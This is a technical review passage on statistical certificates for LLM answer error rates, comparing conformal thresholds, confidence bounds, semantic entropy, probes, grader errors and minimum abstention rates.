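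*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) uses a simpler procedure. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration questions the system would answer, m, and the wrong answers among them, w. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. For 95% confidence, this is the largest error rate at which the probability of w or fewer errors in m answers is at least 5%. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose bound does not exceed the target error rate.

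The Clopper–Pearson bound is exact for independent right-or-wrong grades, so it is tighter than Hoeffding's. Suppose the company fixes a threshold, and 18 of the 600 calibration answers below it are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 8.0% on selective risk, and Clopper–Pearson gives about 4.4%. If the target is 5%, the company could use this threshold only with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

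Trying many thresholds creates more chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck. COIN handles this by requiring every stricter threshold to pass too. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every threshold, because the strictest ones answer too few calibration questions to pass. The company can instead test a list of thresholds fixed in advance and stop at the first failure, as *SHIFT-JEV* does. It can start the list with a threshold that should answer enough questions. It can then end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most 5%. This argument doesn't need Wang and colleagues' assumption that risk rises steadily as the threshold loosens.

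The tests of COIN used TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the score, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice collection. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Average selective risk over 100 random splits stayed below the targets. These averages don't directly test the 95% claim, which is about how many splits exceed the target. With a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 49% for conformal alignment.

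For Vicuna-13B at a 25% target error rate, the reported share of right answers kept was 92% with Hoeffding's bound and 79% with Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than Clopper–Pearson on the same data, so it can't really have kept more answers. Its reported figure is probably higher because the scoring rule counted a split as zero if the error rate on its test half exceeded the target. This happens by chance more often when the threshold is closer to the limit, as it tends to be with Clopper–Pearson.

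Choosing a threshold without a confidence bound risks missing the error target. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) measured this risk on signal data rather than text. When thresholds were chosen only because their observed error rate met the target, the error rate later exceeded the target in up to 73% of trials. Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds kept violations within the promised level when the data were exchangeable. When deployment data came in groups, the certificates were no longer justified, and a cautious correction for each group left almost all inputs unanswered.

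### What the score contributes

A certificate of this kind is valid for any uncertainty score, because its validity comes from the calibration grades and the assumption that they resemble deployment. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes the bound as a safety layer on top of whatever uncertainty estimate the company prefers. The paper names exchangeability as its assumption, but bounding the error rate on fresh questions also requires independence, as the shared-prefix example showed.

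The score determines how many questions the system can answer. Suppose again that 30% of answers are wrong and the target is 10%. With random scores, the risk is about 30% at every threshold, so the certificate allows no answers. Score A also allows none, because its risk never falls below 17.6%. With score B and many graded answers, the system could answer about 45% of questions. A better score lets the system answer more questions but doesn't make its certificate more valid, and you can't tell from AUROC alone which score would allow more answers.

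### Confident errors

If a model has learned a popular myth and repeats it in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as when all ten samples give the correct answer. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Uncertainty scores can do much worse on TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions, than on more ordinary questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. P(True) ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so for some models it scored wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than not. On three more ordinary collections, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B.

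The result may somewhat understate how well semantic entropy detects errors. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers to the same questions, but semantic entropy normally gives each question one score, which can't separate a right answer from a wrong one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well semantic entropy would detect errors in answers the models wrote themselves. However, the audit of agreement on graduate-level science questions gives independent evidence that confident errors can be common.

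Classifiers that read a model's internal activations, known as probes, did much better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models. But they need labeled examples and may not transfer to other question collections. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other collections, depending on the model. Training on several collections raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for the larger, instruction-tuned models.

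Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) find a similar problem in medicine. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes trained on one set of exam questions lost 0.12 AUROC on a second set and 0.21 on a third. On the original set, the probes beat word-level entropy and self-consistency by 6 to 11 points and matched P(True). The probes' raw scores were also poor estimates of the probability that an answer was right. This wouldn't invalidate a certificate, because a certificate sets its threshold from grades and doesn't treat the score as a probability. It would be more serious if the relationship between scores and errors changed after calibration.

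A certificate built on semantic entropy can't identify confident errors any better than the score itself, but it accounts for how often they occur. Suppose 500 calibration answers have zero entropy. If 90 of them are myths, the risk at the strictest possible threshold is about 18%, so a system with a 10% risk target answers nothing. A test whose threshold was chosen without grades would accept all 500. If only 20 are myths, the certificate allows the system to publish the zero-entropy answers, including all 20 myths.

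### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a hallucination test with a certificate fairly, researchers should use the same questions, correctness labels, uncertainty score and answer rate. Under these conditions, the certificate can't be more accurate than the test. For example, if both rank 1,000 questions by semantic entropy and answer the 600 with the lowest entropy, they answer the same questions and make the same errors.

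The two methods differ in how they choose a threshold. A useful experiment would give both methods the same calibration data, let each choose a threshold for the same target, and repeat this with many calibration sets. It would then report how often each method exceeds the target and how many questions it answers.

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) is the closest study under distribution shift. It tests question answering when the system must limit its selective risk and also answer a minimum share of questions. Its two formal methods had no violations across 1,024 settings, but one certified a threshold in 583 settings and the other in only 8. The method that certified 583 is labeled an oracle, which suggests that it has information about the shift that a company would lack. A plug-in method with no joint guarantee for risk and answer rate had statistically significant violations in 662 settings,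 and a weighted conformal method had them in 40.

In the study, limiting risk requires graded calibration answers, while guaranteeing the answer rate requires ungraded questions from deployment. Each guarantee needs a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. Errors in the model of the shift add a further penalty.

*Certify or Refuse* compares certificates with other ways of choosing a threshold, which answers much of the question about validity, but it doesn't compare them with a hallucination test such as the one by Li and colleagues. *SHIFT-JEV* keeps the certification procedure fixed and varies the score. It also tests conformal prediction sets, which exceeded the 10% limit on selective risk in a third to a half of cases because they guarantee coverage, not selective risk.

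Other comparisons fix the answer rate but have no certificate. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a model and let the system answer only if the versions agreed strongly enough. At the same answer rate, it was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy and another method. When they corrupted the supporting text of multiple-choice questions, the share of questions the system answered fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. This added caution is desirable, but it doesn't bound the errors that remain.

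None of these studies compares a hallucination test and a certificate under shift with all four conditions fixed. The available evidence supports using a confidence bound when choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how much protection the bound gives under the shifts a factual question service would face.

### The case for using scores anyway

A company launching a new service may have no graded answers, so it can't calibrate a certificate. It can still compute semantic entropy from the first day and send the most uncertain tenth of answers to a person or a search tool. This requires no assumption about future questions, as long as the company doesn't claim a particular error rate.

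Semantic entropy doesn't need training on labeled answers, which also helps when the questions change. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on graded answers, and the classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different collection. Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes they tested, though a stable average doesn't guarantee good performance on every new subject.

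Semantic entropy also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. A claim filter can use such a score.

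The extra computation is moderate. Ten short answers require ten extra generations, plus the checks for shared meaning. If the method compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, in both directions, it needs 18 checks when all ten answers agree and at most 90 when they all differ. In an announcement from the University of Oxford, Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the project, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" when reliability matters. P(True) needs less computation if the company leaves out the sampled alternatives.

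A score also distinguishes between answers covered by the same certificate. Two published answers may both fall under the same 10% limit, although one had zero entropy and the other was just below the threshold. The company could mark the second as less certain or check it first, because it is more likely to change on another attempt. The company can't determine the probability that either answer is wrong from the entropy alone.

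## Limits common to all certificates: single questions, grading errors and abstention

Neither a certificate nor semantic entropy gives the probability that a particular answer is wrong. Even with i.i.d. questions and perfect grades, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each question separately, under every possible distribution, without returning mostly uninformative answers.

To see why, suppose a claim filter had this guarantee. A calibration set of 1,000 questions has at most a 0.1% chance of including a question that makes up one in a million of those users ask. Suppose also that there is a second world in which the model writes the same answers with the same confidence scores, but every claim in its answer to this question is false. Only an empty answer is free of false claims in that world, so the filter must delete everything at least 90% of the time. Unless the question is in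 the calibration set, the filter has the same inputs in both worlds, so it produces the same output. It must therefore return an empty answer at least 89.9% of the time in the first world too, even if all the model's claims there are true.

The argument applies to every rare question, which probably includes most questions people ask a factual service. A method could meet the requirement by emptying nine answers in ten at random and publishing the rest unfiltered, but nobody would want to use it. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, credit the impossibility result to earlier work by Vovk and by Barber and co-authors. The company could rule out the second world by assuming that the model is about equally reliable on similar questions, but it can't check this assumption for a question that nobody has graded.

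### Guarantees for groups of questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, relax the impossible goal. Let Z be 1 if the filtered answer contains no false claim and 0 otherwise. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every question X if and only if

E[f(X) × (Z − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f. Their method satisfies this equation only for a family of functions that the company chooses, namely all weighted sums of a fixed list of features. If one feature is 1 for questions about obscure people and 0 for all others, the equation says that coverage among questions about obscure people is exactly 1 − α.

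The threshold is then also a weighted sum of the features, and quantile regression finds the weights by minimizing a total loss. Each answer adds 1 − α per unit of distance if its cutoff lies above its threshold and α per unit if it lies below. Raising one group's threshold slightly therefore increases the loss by α per unit for every cutoff below it and reduces the loss by 1 − α per unit for every cutoff above it. These changes balance at the minimum, so with α = 0.1 and 100 answers in the group, about 10 cutoffs lie above the threshold. The fit includes the new question, with a trial value in place of its unknown cutoff. By exchangeability, the new question's cutoff is no more likely than the others in its group to be among those 10. Some cutoffs fall exactly on the threshold, and the method randomizes these cases to make the coverage exact.

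The company could already set a separate threshold for each topic, but this method also allows overlapping groups and numerical features such as prompt length. It also covers some distribution shifts, because a nonnegative f acts like the weights for a changed mix of questions. The guarantee therefore holds under any new mix whose weights belong to the family, even one the company doesn't know. As before, the questions within each group must stay the same.

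The proof assumes exchangeable data and a finite list of features. It also requires that an empty answer never counts as a failure and that deleting a claim never makes an answer worse. The guarantee still averages over calibration sets and over the questions in each group. Smaller groups make it more specific but require more graded answers in total. At a 90% target, 100 separate groups need at least nine graded answers each, or 900 in total.

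Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter standard would have left little text for some subjects. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with the popularity of the person's page. When the method used five popularity groups as features, the failure rate stayed close to the target in every group. The filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. This is the right adjustment, but it leaves the shortest biographies for the people about whom readers have the fewest other sources.

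In the medical experiment, a strict target of 90% removed most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's claims. A filter based on agreement among samples kept 24% of them on average, and a combination of four scores, trained to keep as many claims as possible, kept 39%. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the target vary from question to question. The company asks to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the method reports the probability of an error-free answer that it can support. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, but lowering the target to 63% kept nearly all of it.

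The reported probabilities lay mostly between 50% and 85% and closely matched the observed frequencies. The method needs separate data to learn which level to report, and its features must include the ranges of reported levels. It then guarantees that among questions in a chosen group with a reported level between, say, 60% and 65%, the share of error-free answers equals the average reported level. The 63% for the shingles question therefore applies to a set of questions with similar levels and isn't the probability that this particular answer is free of errors.

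### Thresholds that follow the prompt

Two methods from 2026 adapt the threshold to each prompt, but they have different guarantees. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt's embedding to predict how strict its threshold should be. It divides the uncertainty scores by this prediction, then calibrates in the usual way on separate data. If the data are exchangeable and the rescaled scores have no ties, coverage is at least 1 − α however poor the predictions are, but only on average over all prompts.

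The evidence for better coverage within categories is experimental. The tests used 300 long generated answers in each of eight categories, with an 80% coverage target. With a single threshold for Gemma-3 12B, coverage ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. Adaptive thresholds narrowed this range to 78–81% without using the category labels. Both methods removed about the same number of claims, including more than 80% of the correct ones for both Gemma and Mistral 7B. Results with adaptive thresholds also varied more between random splits, so a company with a single calibration set would have less reason to expect such even coverage.

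The method of Ye and colleagues has a guarantee for chosen features. It returns a set of sampled answers and adapts the approach of Cherian and colleagues to the probability that the set contains at least one correct answer. The basic theorem assumes exchangeability. A second version, CFC-PAC, aims to provide a guarantee for the calibration set the company actually drew. It also requires bounded features, a penalty on large regression weights and a score distribution without jumps. As stated, this second guarantee again averages over all questions.

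On TriviaQA with a 75% target, a single threshold reached 74.9% coverage overall but only 56.7% in the worse of two groups. CFC-PAC reached 75.3% overall and 74.6% in the worse group. The simpler version, CFC, reached only 72.7% overall, probably because the version in the experiment cuts the set short after the best accepted answer, a step the theorem doesn't cover. At a 70% target, CFC-PAC's coverage in the worse group was 69% with the features the researchers chose, but 53% with the entropy of the answers as the only feature. A company that doesn't know which questions are hard for its model may choose features that give it little protection on them.

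### When the grader is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the grades are correct. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the claims in its own answers by comparing them with reference responses, many of which a language model had written. With ExAUL, Lee and colleagues allow a user's thumbs-down to define an error, so a service could meet its target error rate while giving false answers that its users like.

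The gap between labeled and true risk follows from counting. Among the answered questions, start with the share that the grader labels wrong. Add the wrong answers that the grader passed, and subtract the right answers that it failed:

true selective risk = labeled risk + false passes − false failures.

Dropping the last term gives an upper bound. True selective risk is at most the labeled risk plus the share of answered questions that the grader wrongly marked correct.

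Suppose the company's automatic grader agrees with people on 91.69% of 4,300 answers, about as often as the grader in the ExAUL experiments did. They disagree on about 357 answers, or 8.3%, but only false passes count against the company's 5% risk target. If a quarter of the disagreements, or 89 answers, are false passes, they add 2.1 percentage points of risk, and the company can meet its target with a labeled risk of up to 2.9%. If three quarters are false passes, they add 6.2 points, and no labeled risk is low enough. The company can't determine which case it is in from the agreement rate alone.

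The company also has to measure false passes among the questions it answers. If it answers 60% of the 4,300 questions and all 89 false passes are among them, they make up 3.4% of the answered questions (89/2,580). This is plausible because a grader trained on similar text may pass the same myths that the model repeats with confidence. Adding more automatic graders may not help much because, as Gao and colleagues note, different language models often make highly correlated errors as judges.

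A small check of a grader can't show that it rarely marks false claims as correct. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on 40 claims and found that most disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked wrong. Errors in this direction make a certificate more cautious than necessary. But even if a grader made no false passes (false claims marked correct) in 40 random checks, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 7.2%. The error rate can also be higher per answer than per claim. If false passes make up 2% of claims and every filtered answer has four claims, up to 8% of answers could contain a false pass.

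### A few human grades and many automatic ones

Adding an upper bound from automatic grades to one from human grades can give a worse result than using the human grades alone. Suppose the automatic grader labels 18 of 600 answered questions wrong, which gives a 95% bound of about 4.4% on labeled risk. People then check 500 other answered questions and find 10 wrong answers that the grader passed, which gives a bound of about 3.4%. The sum is 7.8%, but it holds with only 90% confidence because either bound may fail. If the people also confirm 15 errors that the grader caught, they have found 25 errors in 500 answers. Those human grades alone give a 95% bound of about 6.9%, so the company would do better to ignore the automatic grades.

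Prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that inspired the work of Gao and colleagues, makes better use of automatic and human grades by combining them. Suppose the automatic grader labels 3% of 10,000 answers wrong, and people check a random 500 of them. They find 10 wrong answers that the grader passed and 2 correct answers that it failed. The grader therefore missed a net 8 errors in 500, or 1.6 percentage points, and adding this to the 3% gives an estimate of 4.6% for the true risk. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 disagreements. The standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 for an estimate from the 500 human grades alone.

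Gao and colleagues set each answer's chance of a human audit in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of the human grade. An answer with an estimated 50% chance of being wrong is about 3.6 times as likely to be audited as one with an estimated 2% chance. The method needs i.i.d. items and known audit probabilities that never fall below a fixed minimum, but it doesn't need accurate automatic graders.

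The method estimates an average over all items, not selective risk, which is the average error on answered questions. But if the company fixes its abstention threshold in advance, it can estimate selective risk by applying the method only to the answered questions. This still treats human grades as the truth, and Mohri and Hashimoto's experience with crowd workers suggests that the company should check its human graders too.

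### How much a system has to leave unanswered

Even with perfect grades and unlimited calibration data, a model that errs too often can meet a strict target only by declining questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates the minimum it must decline. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from right-or-wrong outcomes to any bounded loss.

Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, α the target for the answers it gives, M the largest possible loss and a the share of questions it declines. The answered questions contribute at most α(1 − a) to μ, and the declined ones contribute at most Ma. So μ ≤ α(1 − a) + Ma, which rearranges to

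a ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Kotte's example is a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from text. Its base risk is 0.24, the target is 0.10 and the largest loss is 1, so the model must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. The same arithmetic applies to answers that are either right or wrong. If 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the system must withhold at least 156 answers. If all 156 are wrong, 84 errors remain among the other 844 answers.

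The floor is higher when the largest possible loss on an answer is smaller, because each refusal then removes less loss. If the largest loss were 0.5, the floor would be 0.14/0.40, or 35%.

For factual questions, Kotte reports average base risks of 0.44 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on Natural Questions for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At a 10% target, the abstention floors are 37.9% and 78.2%. Stronger models would have lower floors. Kotte also required answers to match the reference exactly, which probably raised the floors by counting some right answers as wrong. Such errors make the system decline questions needlessly, while grading wrong answers as right lets it answer too many.

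### How a weak score raises the floor

The system can reach the 15.6% floor only if every answer it withholds is wrong. If a share r of the withheld answers is wrong, replacing M with r in the same calculation gives a ≥ (μ − α)/(r − α). For a base risk of 0.24 and a target of 0.10, this minimum rises quickly as r falls.

| Share of withheld answers that are wrong | Minimum share of questions declined |
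|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 28.0% |
| 40% | 46.7% |
| 24% (random withholding) | 100% |

A company that needs a confidence bound must decline somewhat more questions. With 1,000 answered calibration questions, Hoeffding's margin of 0.039 lowers the allowed observed risk from 0.10 to 0.061. The company must then withhold 19% of answers, even if its confidence score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

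Kotte tested six scores and three confidence bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets up to 20%. The most effective bound certified a threshold in only 80. Most of these 80 came from tasks where the loss varied little, such as extracting data into a fixed format. Even with the target relaxed to 40%, only 13% of the question-answering combinations could be certified. Blending several scores ranked errors slightly better on average, but it never certified a threshold where every individual score had failed to.

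Adjusting the threshold during deployment doesn't remove the floor either. Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and deployed them on another where the base risk was at least 0.40. With a 10% target, both a fixed threshold and adaptive conformal inference missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. In the runs that met it, the systems declined nearly everything.

### Answering wrongly, or being wrong when answering

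A 10% risk limit can apply to all questions or only to those the system answers. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the risk over all questions "marginal deployment risk". For right-or-wrong grades, it is the probability that the system answers a new question and gets it wrong, which equals the selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) times the answer rate. Suppose a model with a 24% error rate answers 40% of questions, chosen at random. It answers 9.6% of all questions wrongly, so it meets a 10% limit on marginal deployment risk, but each answer a user receives still has a 24% chance of being wrong.

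The marginal limit is easier to meet because every refusal counts as no error. The system must refuse at least (μ − α)/r of the questions, where r is the error rate among the refused answers. With a base risk μ of 0.24 and a limit α of 10%, this minimum is 14% for a perfect score and about 58% for a random one, whereas a random score can never meet the same limit on selective risk. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal version when there is a fixed budget for losses, so it might suit a company that pays a refund for each wrong answer. A reader deciding whether to trust the answers shown needs the selective version.

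Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also argue for the selective version, since the user can see whether the system answered. They use Bayes' rule to bound the accuracy of the answers the system gives. If the model is right on 60% of questions, and the system answers 50% of questions and keeps 70% of the right answers, then 0.7 × 0.6/0.5, or 84%, of its answers are right. Their bound holds in the experiment they show, with a small model on simple questions, but the proof has a gap because it uses the observed accuracy on the calibration set as the true accuracy. Exchangeability only makes the two equal on average over calibration sets. With 1,000 i.i.d. calibration questions and an observed accuracy of 60%, a 95% lower bound on the true accuracy is about 56%, which reduces the 84% to about 79%.

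Bai and Jin provide finite-sample guarantees for both kinds of risk, assuming only exchangeable data and a loss between 0 and 1. The loss can take intermediate values, such as a scaled count of the key findings that a radiology report gets wrong. Their method, SCoRE, uses the calibration data to compute a nonnegative number E for each new question, such that the expected value of loss × E is at most 1. If the system answers only when E is at least 1/α, then αE is at least 1 whenever it answers, so the loss it incurs is never more than α × loss × E. That product has an expected value of at most α, which gives the marginal guarantee.

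To control selective risk, SCoRE jointly decides which questions in a batch to answer and bounds the expected average loss among those it answers. A batch with no answers counts as zero loss. If the system declined every question in half of its batches, the average error rate among answers in the other half could be 20% and a 10% guarantee would still hold.
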